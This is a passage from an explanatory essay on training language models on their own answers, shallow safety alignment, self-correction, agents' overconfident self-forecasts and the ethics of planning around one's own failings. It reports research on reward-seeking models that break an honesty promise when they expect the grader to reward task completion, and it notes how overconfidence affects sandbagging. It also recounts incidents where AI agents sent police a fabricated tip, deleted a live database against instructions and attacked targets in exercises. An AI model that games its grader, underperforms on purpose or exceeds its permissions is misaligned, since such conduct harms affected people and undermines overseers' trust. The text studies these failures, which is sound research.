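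Safety training on its own answers reduced Qwen2.5-7B's average rate of harmful replies from 4.59% to 1.48%, while the best competing method reached 3.75%. General ability stayed about the same. The effect was smaller on Llama models. Llama-3-8B's rate fell from 3.75% to 3.54%, while a competing method lowered it to 2.49%. The competing methods used far more data and different training objectives, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training on a model's own answers. None of the twelve benchmarks directly measures over-refusal, which is a relevant risk when the teacher refuses everything.

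### Returning to a refusal

A model that reliably refuses harmful requests never starts a harmful answer, so training it on its own answers gives it no practice at stopping halfway through one.

Qi and colleagues compared the probabilities that safety-trained models and their original versions gave to each token of the same harmful answers. The probabilities were very different for the first few tokens and similar after that, so safety training had mainly changed how the models began their answers. This is often enough to prevent a harmful answer, because a model that begins by refusing tends to continue refusing. When Qi and colleagues made a Llama-2 model without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

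The problem is easier to see in the probability of a harmful answer:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening)

Training can bring the chance of a harmful answer close to zero by reducing only the chance of a harmful opening. If a model opens harmfully once in 10,000 answers, and reinforcement learning draws 5,000 answers to harmful requests, at most about half of such training runs will include a harmful opening. The chance that the model continues harmfully after such an opening therefore hardly affects the reward, and training leaves it unchanged. Demonstrations don't teach the model to recover either, because people have no reason to write half a harmful answer and then refuse. Similarly, ALVINN's driver always kept to the middle of the road, so the demonstrations didn't show how to return to it.

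This matters because unlucky random sampling or someone trying to misuse the model can produce a harmful opening.

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 artificial examples in which a refusal directly follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. Half of the time they left out the harmful part, so that the training still included ordinary refusals. They also added harmless requests paired with the model's own earlier answers, to preserve its usual behaviour.

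When an answer already began with five harmful tokens, the original model continued it harmfully 42.1% of the time and the retrained one 2.8%. With 40 tokens, the rates were 57.0% and 4.5%. The retrained model was nearly as helpful as the original, winning 49.5% of comparisons with a reference model, compared with 51.8% for the original. Fine-tuning the model on harmful examples could still undo the safety training.

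These artificial examples worked, although Wu, Kapur and colleagues' artificial mistakes failed to teach models to correct themselves. A likely reason is that the right response to a harmful opening is the same whatever the opening was. Pomerleau could likewise calculate how to steer back from any position. To correct a faulty proof, however, a model has to find the particular step that went wrong.

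Later work keeps the diagnosis but looks for other remedies. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes the problem to incomplete learning at later token positions. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes current safety training as shallow, but accepts that a few early tokens will determine the outcome. Its model first assesses the request in writing and states an explicit decision, and training mostly affects those tokens instead of the first words of a refusal.

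*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of teaching refusals from stored data. No method achieved all three of the paper's aims, which were refusals that don't depend on a few internal components, don't reduce general ability and can be corrected by developers with small edits. A Gemma model that learned from pairs of better and worse answers gave harmful replies to 3.4% of adversarial requests, but refused 31.6% of safe ones. When it learned from answers with written reasoning, it refused 0.8% of safe requests, but gave harmful replies to 38.6% of adversarial ones. The study left out methods that use fresh answers from the model, so whether those would do better is an open question.

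### Learning to correct mistakes

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, had Gemini models answer a question, then asked them to look for errors and answer again without telling them whether the first answer was right. Without special training, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 52.6% on its first answers to a set of mathematics problems and 41.4% on its second, because it changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

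The first method was supervised fine-tuning on the original model's wrong answers, each paired with a correct one. As training went on, the model got better at correcting these stored mistakes but worse at correcting the ones it was now making. In programming, the training raised the model's success at repairing another model's faulty programs from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when the trained model revised its own programs, its score fell from 56.1% to 54.3%.

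Training a model on its own fresh mistakes removes this mismatch, but ordinary reinforcement learning still didn't teach self-correction. The models learned to give their best first answer and then repeat it, which can score equally well in training.

Kumar and colleagues' solution has two stages. In the first, the model learns to improve its second answers while a penalty keeps its first answers close to those of the original model. In the second, it learns both, and the second answer earns a bonus:

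bonus = α × (score of second answer − score of first answer)

With both stages, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 60.0% on its first answers and 64.4% on its second. Without the bonus, it scored 62.6% on its second answers. Self-correction improved mostly because the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% after. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%, although there were also fewer wrong answers to correct. The gain from a second answer was larger in programming, where the score rose from 52.4% to 64.6%.

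Nam and colleagues later succeeded using wrong answers placed in a conversation. This suggests that the mistakes needn't always be the model's own, as long as the model practises its own replies to them and is rewarded for correct ones.

### The grader's standard

Kumar and colleagues' bonus could teach a model to make mistakes on purpose if training gave the first answer credit for the bonus. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one scores 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 over both attempts, while two right answers score only 2. There is little sign that the models learned to make deliberate mistakes. Their first answers improved in mathematics and got only slightly worse in programming, where the score fell from 53.7% to 52.4%.

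Demonstrations reflect the standard of whoever wrote them, but when a model trains on its own answers, the standard comes from a grader. The model may then learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing what its developers wanted. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves the same as a well-intentioned one whenever the grader rewards what the developers wanted.

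To tell them apart, Højmark and colleagues changed what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. They trained another copy on documents in which these preferences are swapped. They used documents instead of prompts because models that read about such a conflict in a prompt sometimes recognised it as a test and chose the answer that would look good.

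They applied this to two stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest, but it could finish a coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke it.

| Stage of training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
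|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it expected the grader to reward. Before it learned from any documents, it broke the promise about as often as in the 87% case, so the documents mainly changed its behavior when they described a grader that rewards honesty.

The same trend appeared with harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, models from later stages more often followed the grader's preference over that of users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. When two of those three conflicted with each other, the models' preferences changed much less across stages. This makes it less likely that later models were simply more responsive to the documents in general.

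Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to make the problem worse, because working out what the grader will reward is useful in many kinds of task. Suppose training is split equally among ten kinds of task. A trick that works in only one kind can earn rewards in at most a tenth of training, while a habit of guessing what the grader checks can earn them throughout. Adding ten more kinds of task halves the share of training that rewards the trick, but the habit can still earn rewards in all of it. More varied training, a common remedy for bad habits, could favour this one.

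Learning to cheat also made the model's behaviour depend more on its beliefs about the grader. Changing those beliefs shifted behaviour by 33 percentage points on average in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and by 86 points in a version that had learned to cheat on tests for reward.

The o3 experiment compares stages of one training run, so it doesn't show that training on the model's own answers caused the reward-seeking. A model that only copies demonstrations isn't trained to raise a score, but it could still learn to seek reward if a reward-seeking model had written the demonstrations. The result also comes from a model without safety training, and the strength of the trend varied between tests.

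As the 9% in the table shows, the later model kept its promise more reliably than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, but that belief came from documents about a grader. Højmark and colleagues warn that a reward-seeking model may behave badly where oversight is missing or flawed, which is where developers most need it to be honest.

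## Agents deciding whether to attempt a risky task

SARSA's values reflect how often it makes mistakes, but the algorithm doesn't output that rate. Users can prompt a language model to estimate how likely it is to succeed. This estimate matters most for agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools and may delete files, spend money or send messages.

### When an attempt is worth it

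Suppose success gains G, failure loses L, and declining the task gains and loses nothing. If the chance of success is p, an attempt is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average, so the agent should attempt the task only if:

p > L / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 3, the threshold is 75%. An agent that estimates its chance of success at 85% accepts the task and expects to gain 0.4 (0.85 − 0.15 × 3). If its true chance is 60%, it loses 0.6 on average (0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6). If the agent estimates 60% when its true chance is 85%, it declines and gives up an average gain of 0.4, much as the card-playing model avoided diamonds.

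The chance of success, p, has to account for the agent's own later mistakes, so it can be low for a long task even if every step looks safe by itself.

The tired walker's choice follows the same formula. Compared with the road, a safe crossing of the ledge gains 20 and a fall loses 275. The ledge is the better choice only if the chance of a safe crossing is above 275/295, or about 93%, which is why the two routes break even at about 7 careless steps in 100.

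A wrong forecast changes the decision only if the threshold lies between the forecast and the true chance of success. When the loss from failure, L, is much larger than the gain from success, G, even a small error can change the decision. If L is 99 times G, the threshold is 99%. An agent that puts its chance of success at 99.5% when it is really 95% will attempt the task and lose an average of 4G per attempt.

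### Contracts for a dollar

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) compares models' forecasts with their results in three experiments.

In the first, models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chances of solving each of 1,140 short Python problems from a test called BigCodeBench. Barkan and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning, because a model that reasons could solve the problem before making its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, even though Barkan and colleagues warned in the prompt that a wrong prediction could lead to "a very costly mistake". The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the less capable ones, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

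Most models' forecasts still ranked tasks better than random forecasts would. Barkan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a task the model solved had a higher forecast than a task it failed, which is 0.5 for random forecasts. A model can rank tasks well and still be overconfident about all of them.

The second experiment attached money to the forecasts by offering each model nine contracts in a row for BigCodeBench problems. The model earned $1 for a correct solution, lost $1 for a wrong one, and could decline any contract. To maximise its average profit, it should therefore accept when its chance of success is above 50%. Each model could solve half of its problems, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average, while accepting only the solvable ones earned an average of $0.50 per contract offered. The models could see the results of their earlier contracts.

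Some models learned from this. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted about half of its offers, the ideal share, and its profits rose. Profits also rose for the other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. GPT-4.1's forecasts hardly changed, and it earned about nothing throughout. After eight contracts, all the models were still overconfident, with average forecasts above 50%.

The models that improved did so mainly by accepting fewer contracts, and their ranking scores rose only slightly. Suppose a model can solve 70% of the problems it ranks in the top half and 30% of the rest. It earns nothing if it accepts every contract and $0.20 per contract if it accepts only the top half, even though its ranking is the same in both cases.

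Barkan and colleagues checked whether the models used their forecasts sensibly. For each model and each running total of profit, they looked for a threshold forecast above which the model accepted and below which it declined. These thresholds accounted for nearly all decisions, and the decisions were close to what a rational agent would choose if the forecasts were right. The models lost money mainly because their forecasts were too high.

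The models were also risk-averse. For example, a model that accepts a contract only when its forecast chance of success is above 70% weighs a $1 loss 2.33 times as heavily as a $1 gain (0.7/0.3). This risk aversion partly offset the models' overconfidence, and it explains why a modest drop in forecasts could lead a model to decline many more contracts.

The test may make the decisions look more consistent than they were. Each model wrote its forecast and its decision in the same reply, so it could match the decision to the number it had just written. And if a model accepts almost everything, a very low threshold will fit almost all of its choices.

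The third experiment tested ten models on 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. Each model could use its tools up to 70 times per task and gave a new forecast after every use. Barkan and colleagues expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task, but all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose slowly on tasks they went on to fail. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model tested, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

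### Harder tasks and newer models

Models' predictions of their own success can be far off on difficult tasks. In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) asked three models to predict, from the task description alone, their success at tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, overestimated its success by 13 percentage points. Two small models, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, overestimated theirs by 22 and 38 points. On the harder benchmark, Terminal-Bench 2.1, the three models overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points, respectively.

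*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three leading models from late 2025 on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One copy of each model attempted the tasks and another estimated the chance of success. The table shows the estimates the second copy made after seeing the finished code, next to the advance forecasts for Terminal-Bench.

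| Model | Tasks | Average forecast | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | SWE-bench Pro | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | SWE-bench Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | SWE-bench Pro | 61% | 27% |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | about 77% | 62% |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | about 56% | 32% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | about 63% | 22% |

GLM-5.2 has one of the smallest gaps in the table, but its average forecast is just above the 75% threshold from the first example and its success rate is below it. An agent with those figures would accept the task and lose on average. Qwen3.5-9B's gap is much larger but would do no harm at that threshold, because an agent with its inflated forecast would still decline the task.

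An example from Suvarna and colleagues suggests that a model may judge how hard a task looks in general rather than how hard it is for that model. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated their chance of solving the same task at 88%, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

More information didn't clearly improve the forecasts. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, GPT's ranking score fell from 0.62 before the work began to 0.58 after the code was finished, and Claude's fell from 0.64 to 0.55, though these differences could be due to chance. In one case, the forecaster identified the main risk in advance and estimated a 45% chance of success, then raised its estimate to 82% after seeing plausible code that turned out to be wrong.

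Partway through the work, the forecasts fell for 97% of Claude's tasks and 71% of GPT's. They fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed. Three quarters of the way through, Claude's average forecast was 17%, below its true success rate of 27%, so an agent that followed these forecasts might abandon work it was about to complete. Barkan and colleagues saw the opposite drift in the Sonnet models, but in that study the model doing the work also made the forecasts.

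A second opinion from another model would seldom have helped. In 87% of cases, all three models predicted the same outcome before work on the task began, and only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Models seem to judge themselves better on single questions. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* tested whether models act on their confidence, without asking them to report it. Leading models released since early 2024 showed increasing evidence that they can do this on factual and reasoning questions.

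### Training better forecasts

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small agent to forecast whether it would complete household tasks in a text game called ALFWorld. At every step, the agent wrote its next action and its chance of eventual success, c. After the attempt, each forecast earned a reward of:

1 − (c − Y)²

Y is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. On average, this reward is highest for an honest forecast. If the true chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% gives an average reward of 0.76, and a forecast of 85% gives 0.70. Because the outcomes come from the agent's own attempts, its forecasts reflect its usual mistakes, as SARSA's values do. The forecasts would presumably also become outdated if later training made the agent more skilful.

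The gap between forecasts and results fell from 42 percentage points to between 5 and 12, depending on the version of the reward. The agent completed about as many tasks as before. But much of the improvement came from learning that failure was common. The average forecast fell from 47.5% to between 8% and 16%, while only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that always forecast 5.7% would have had almost no gap, but its forecasts would have been useless for choosing between tasks.

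The trained forecasts helped with some choices. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest forecasts, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agent also learned to recognise hard tasks from its first step, whereas the original agent, when it always chose its most likely answer, gave every task a 50% chance at that point. But it didn't get better at telling good attempts at a task from bad ones, so such training could help an agent decide whether to start but is less useful for deciding when to stop. In a second game, TextWorld, the agent did get better at judging its attempts, but only in the first few steps.

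Better forecasts would not always make an agent safer. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack is more dangerous if it can predict and avoid actions that would fail and expose it. Overconfidence also makes it harder for a model to hide its abilities by aiming for a chosen score on a test. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the problems but believes it can solve 90%. If it aims for 50% by failing some on purpose, it will score about 33%, and testers may notice.

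### Incidents with other causes

Some harmful actions have little to do with an agent misjudging its chance of success. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

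The form was for sending police tips about an unsolved homicide. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented tip on July 18 while making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone matching the description, although the website contained no description. The police marked the tip as spam and didn't pass it on for investigation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them.

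The model chose the wrong task when it sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip, and a better self-forecast would not have prevented this. It set out to submit a form and succeeded, so a high estimate of p, its probability of success, would have been correct. Any calculation of the task's value should have counted the possible harm to an investigation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the model's instructions prohibited purchases, logins and "destructive" submissions but "did not rule out form submissions". A clearer rule or a request for permission could have stopped the tip.

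In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a company's live database. A poor forecast was only one of the causes. A forecast of disaster might have made the agent hesitate, but the user had told it not to make changes, so it had no permission to run the command however confident it was. If the agent had been able to reach only a test copy, it could not have deleted the live data.

In September 2026, Anthropic assessed earlier incidents in which Claude models had taken offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. The models may have done so because they misjudged whether their targets were real. But when researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still attacked, so better estimates of that chance would help only if the model acted on them.

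### What caution costs

An agent can reduce the risk of a harmful mistake by asking a person first, by choosing steps that it can undo, or by following an instruction to decline when in doubt. All of these cost something in useful work. Suppose an agent receives 100 tasks with G = 1 and L = 3. It would succeed at 60 of them, but its forecasts are too high, so it attempts them all. The comparison below uses invented figures:

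- With an instruction to decline when in doubt, the agent turns down 30 of the tasks it would have completed and 30 of those it would have failed.
- A person who reviews every plan stops 30 of the 40 failures but also 6 of the tasks that would have succeeded. Each review costs 0.1.
- A backup before every task costs 0.05 and cuts the loss from a failure to 0.5.

| Approach | Tasks completed | Achievable tasks not done | Net result |
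|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt everything | 60 | 0 | −60 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Decline when in doubt | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Ask first | 54 | 6 | 14 |
| Back up first | 60 | 0 | 35 |

Making a backup helps because it lowers the chance of success needed to justify an attempt. With a loss of 0.5 for failure, the attempt is worthwhile if that chance is above about a third, or slightly more once the backup itself is counted. The agent's true chance is 60%, so attempting the task is now the right decision even though the agent is overconfident. However, a backup can't undo an email, a payment or a tip to the police, and an agent may not know which of its actions are reversible.

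Asking first takes the agent's time as well as the reviewer's. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 and the finished task is worth 1, an agent that asked before each of 50 steps would incur a total penalty of 5, five times the value of the task. The reviewer must also be able to spot the failures, and a plausible plan can mislead a person as it misled the reviewing models used by Kaddour and colleagues.

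Prompting those reviewers to look for bugs before giving a forecast reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points, but raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount for working and faulty code, so they were lower overall but no better at identifying failures. If the threshold for accepting work is fixed, a uniform drop like this causes more good work to be rejected along with the bad. Gemini's and Claude's forecasts fell more for faulty code, though the difference could be due to chance.

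Telling an agent to be careful when in doubt works only if the agent has doubts when it should. Barkan and colleagues told their models to decline any contract they weren't confident about and to learn from past failures, but GPT-4.1 still accepted too many. A rule about particular kinds of action, such as deleting data or sending messages, doesn't depend on a forecast. But such rules have gaps, as the police form showed, and they also delay harmless actions of the same kind.

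Anthropic's guidance for its own models combines the two approaches. *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training and calls the final authority on its vision for Claude, asks for special caution before potentially destructive actions. It says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before such an action. It also says that waiting for people can take a lot of time on long tasks, and it encourages Claude to find ways to ask them questions, keep its choices reversible and continue working in the meantime.

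This would avoid most of the loss from asking at every step. If 2 of the 50 steps are destructive, the agent asks twice and loses 0.2 instead of 5. It still has to recognise which steps are destructive, and Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always match the document. According to Bot Mutiny, after incidents such as the false tip, Anthropic took the stricter measure of turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. While access is off, the model can't send another false tip from an evaluation, whatever it forecasts, but Anthropic also can't run any internal test that needs the live internet.

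## The wedding invitation: a debate in ethics about one's own future failings

The agents in the previous section mostly failed at tasks because they lacked the skill. People also fail at things they could do, and philosophers disagree about whether people should plan for such failures. In Michael Zimmerman's example, you are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best outcome is that you accept and are pleasant, the second best is that you decline, and the worst is that you accept, get drunk and ruin the day for everyone. Though you could behave well, if you accept you will freely choose to get drunk. The dispute is over whether you should still accept.

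Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, put numbers on a version in which the guest, Alice, would otherwise work on a research paper:

- Accept and stay sober: 20
- Decline and work on the paper: 15
- Accept and get drunk: −20

If Alice had some chance p of staying sober, accepting would be worth 20p − 20(1 − p), which is more than 15 only if p is above 87.5%. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), both sides usually assume there is a definite fact about what she would do, and here she would get drunk. They disagree about whether that fact matters, given that she could stay sober.

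The standard case in the literature is milder and goes back to Holly Smith in 1978. In Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter's 1986 version, Professor Procrastinate receives an invitation to review a book. He is the best person for the job and has the time, so it would be best if he agreed and wrote the review. But if he agrees, he will keep putting it off, and the review will come very late or not at all, which is worse than if he had declined.

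### Possibilism and actualism

Possibilism is the view that you ought to do something if it is part of the best series of acts you can perform over the rest of your life. Alice can accept and stay sober, so on this view she ought to accept. Actualism is the view that you ought to do something if doing it would lead to a better outcome than doing anything else would. Accepting would lead to −20 and declining to 15, so on this view Alice ought to decline.

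Possibilism fits the simple idea that people ought to do the best they can. It also preserves a plausible rule of logic, that if Alice ought to accept and stay sober, then she ought to accept. Jackson and Pargetter, who are actualists, give up this rule. On their view, Alice ought to decline if she compares only her two possible replies, but ought to accept and stay sober if she compares whole plans. She can't do both, but they point out that she could still avoid doing anything wrong. If she accepted and stayed sober, it would no longer be true that accepting leads to disaster, so she would have had no duty to decline.

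The main objection to possibilism is that following it can be disastrous. Cohen and Timmerman imagine that Alice would drive home drunk from the wedding and kill three pedestrians. According to possibilism, she still ought to accept the invitation, however many people would die. Possibilists reply that she also has a conditional obligation: if she isn't going to stay sober, she ought to decline. This is sensible advice, but it relies on a prediction about her own behavior, which possibilists ignore when determining her main obligation.

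A friend who knew Alice well would also tell her to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, accepts this but denies that the friend's advice would be true. He compares Alice to a child who always does the opposite of what adults say. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell the child to turn right. Chappell, in *Portmore on Possibilism* (2009), answers that advice is irrelevant. Anyone who wished Procrastinate well and knew his habits would be exasperated to see him agree, even if they never spoke to him.

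Chappell defends actualism by arguing that possibilism confuses what people can control at some time with what they can control now. Alice decides today whether to accept, but she won't decide whether to drink until the day of the wedding. If nothing she decides today would keep her sober, she has to plan around her drinking.

Critics object that actualism lets people escape duties by having a bad character. Procrastinate has no duty to review the book, but only because he would put it off. Actualism can also require people to do harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a murderer who will kill ten people later unless he kills one now. According to actualism, he ought to kill the one, although he could easily kill nobody.

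Chappell discusses a similar case, in which Tony will badly beat his son later unless he lets off steam now by slapping Valerie. If Tony could give up his violent habits now, actualism would require him to, because that would be his best option. The slap is the right choice only if he can't. This answers part of the objection, since people can't use a fault as an excuse if they could correct it today. But someone whose resolutions never last still has easier duties than a more reliable person.

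Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy can give money to charity tomorrow, and tonight he can either play video games or read Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues for such giving. Andy will give the money only if he reads Singer. Possibilism allows him to play video games because he could still give the money tomorrow, whereas actualism requires him to read Singer.

### Views in between

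According to Douglas Portmore's securitism, you ought to follow the best course of action that you can secure now. Roughly, you can secure a course of action if you could form an intention now that would lead you to carry it out. The attitudes involved must also be reasonable. For example, a man who would eat a healthy dinner only if he irrationally believed that his life depended on it can't secure the healthy dinner in Portmore's sense.

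According to securitism, if Procrastinate would write the review once he firmly resolved to, he ought to agree and make that resolution, even if he will actually agree without meaning it. If he would put the review off whatever he resolved now, he ought to decline.

Cohen and Timmerman object that securitism can give Alice an obligation that will lapse before she has to act on it. Suppose that if she declines, she can spend the evening on her paper, for a total of 15, or on video games, for a total of 5. Whatever she decides now, she will play video games. The best course she can secure now is therefore to decline and play, so securitism says that she ought now to decline and play. But that evening she will be able to work, so she will then be obligated to work instead. The objection doesn't affect her reply to the invitation, since declining is still the best she can secure, but it makes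 it hard to see in what sense she ought now to spend the evening playing.

Timmerman and Cohen proposed a different compromise, called hybridism, in *Moral Obligations*. In one version, Alice has a moral obligation to accept and stay sober, as possibilists think. But there is also a practical "ought" that depends on how she will actually behave, and by this standard she should decline. Declining is still wrong, so others can criticise her for it, but it prevents her from doing something worse. Under hybridism, then, people sometimes practically ought to do wrong, which will not satisfy anyone who thinks that a moral obligation should settle what to do.

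### Hedging against oneself

In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, White asks how people should use predictions about their own free choices. Suppose it would be best to call your mother on Mother's Day and be kind to her, but you usually end up saying something cruel. It seems right to send an email instead. The philosopher Berislav Marušić argues that people who predict their own choices from evidence treat those choices as if they were not up to them. White replies that you can accept full responsibility for what you would say on the phone and still doubt that a resolution you make now will last through the call.

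But White doesn't think people should simply choose whatever has the highest expected value given their faults. In one example, a friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when it will make him popular. Revealing it now may have a higher expected value than staying silent for a while, but his reasoning looks like an excuse.

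White's solution is to limit which reasons can support a second-best choice. A reason counts only if it wouldn't also favour that choice over the best one. Sparing your mother's feelings passes this test, because it is no reason to prefer an email to a kind phone call. Popularity fails, because it would be a reason to reveal the secret even if Pierre could keep it for ever. By the same test, Alice may decline in order not to ruin the wedding, but progress on her paper doesn't count as a reason.

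Some doubtful cases pass White's test. Patty is trying to quit smoking and expects to fail, so she keeps an almost full packet to save $10 later. Saving money doesn't conflict with quitting, so her reason passes. But having cigarettes within reach makes her more likely to relapse, so expecting to fail helps cause her failure. White suggests that when an action makes success more likely, people should perhaps give less weight to the downsides it will have only if they fail. He is unsure whether this needs a separate rule, because throwing the packet away may have the higher expected value anyway.

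In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson define hedging as choosing a worse course of action because you expect not to follow through on a better one. They think White's test forbids too much. In one example, a friend tells Leanne a harmless secret and bets her $20 that she can't keep it until the end of the night. Leanne expects to give in, so she tells it at a moment when it will make her more popular. Suppose the popularity is worth $5 to her. If her chance of staying silent all night is below 25%, trying to do so is worth less than $5 on average, and telling the secret seems sensible. Yet her reason fails White's test, just as Pierre's does.

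Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference with a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Some considerations concern an action's good or bad results, which people can weigh by their probability. Others, such as rules, rights and promises, limit which actions people may consider at all, at least for certain kinds of reason. A chess player who has already moved the king doesn't weigh the benefits of castling, because the rules forbid it. Leanne has only money at stake, so the value of staying silent falls with her chance of success. Pierre owes his friend silence even if he is likely to fail.

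These limits can have exceptions. Suppose a gambling addict has promised to attend a party and then learns that it will be in a casino. Schwenkler and Bierson think the danger to his family's finances could justify breaking the promise, but the chance to go to a more enjoyable party could not. In Cohen and Timmerman's version of the wedding case, Alice has promised to attend, so the danger of ruining the wedding might excuse her, but her research paper would not.

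Schwenkler and Bierson call their position a moderate actualism. They argue that people should take their own faults into account just as they would other people's. For example, a cowardly applicant for a firefighting job should consider that cowardice as seriously as an employer would. Their account depends on Anscombe's distinction, which they don't defend at length. On their account, the answer also depends on how people frame their own decisions. A former smoker who quit by adopting a rule would be confused to bring good cigarettes to a meeting with a smoking friend in case of a lapse, but this could be reasonable for someone who weighs up each cigarette separately.

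### How the learners compare

SARSA resembles actualism because it values an action by what the learner will actually do next, while Q-learning resembles possibilism because it values an action as if the learner will choose the best available action next. With Alice's numbers, SARSA would value accepting at −20 and Q-learning at 20. This comparison is an inference, since none of these philosophers discusses learning algorithms.

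Actualism still requires an accurate forecast. The card-playing model valued a diamond opening by how other players tended to continue, although the model itself would always have gone on to win. Actualists and possibilists would agree that it should open with a diamond.

Q-learning stops resembling possibilism at the cliff. Possibilists consider only what an agent can do, and the learner on the cliff can't decide to stop making random moves. A possibilist who goes by expected value, as Zimmerman does, would therefore take the falls into account and keep away from the edge. Chappell similarly points out that if Tony would later be under a compulsion to beat his son, even possibilists would agree that he ought to slap Valerie now. In the whisky world, Alice could put down her glass at any time, but the gridworld agent loses control of 90% of its moves once it drinks. A possibilist would therefore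 avoid the whisky that a Q-learning agent drinks.

The tired walker's choice shows where the views differ. The road was better with one careless step in ten, and the ledge with none. Suppose that three walkers would all be careless one time in ten on the ledge, for different reasons:

| Why the walker would be careless | Actualism and SARSA | Securitism | Possibilism | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
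| Exhausted legs, which no effort can steady | Road | Road | Road | Ledge |
| Wandering attention, which the walker could control on the ledge but not by any resolution made now | Road | Road | Ledge | Ledge |
| Wandering attention, which a resolution made now would prevent, though the walker won't make one | Road | Ledge | Ledge | Ledge |

The actualism column uses the simple definition. Chappell's version would give the same answer as securitism for the walker who could make a resolution now, because making the resolution is one of the walker's present options.

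On all three ethical views, the exhausted walker should take the road. The views differ only on the walkers who could pay attention. SARSA and Q-learning each treat all three walkers alike, because neither takes into account whether a walker could avoid being careless.

Q-learning would agree with possibilism if it recorded intended steps, the remedy suggested for the whisky world. The exhausted walker intends a careful step but stumbles, so Q-learning would now choose the road. It would still send the inattentive walkers along the ledge, because they choose their careless steps.
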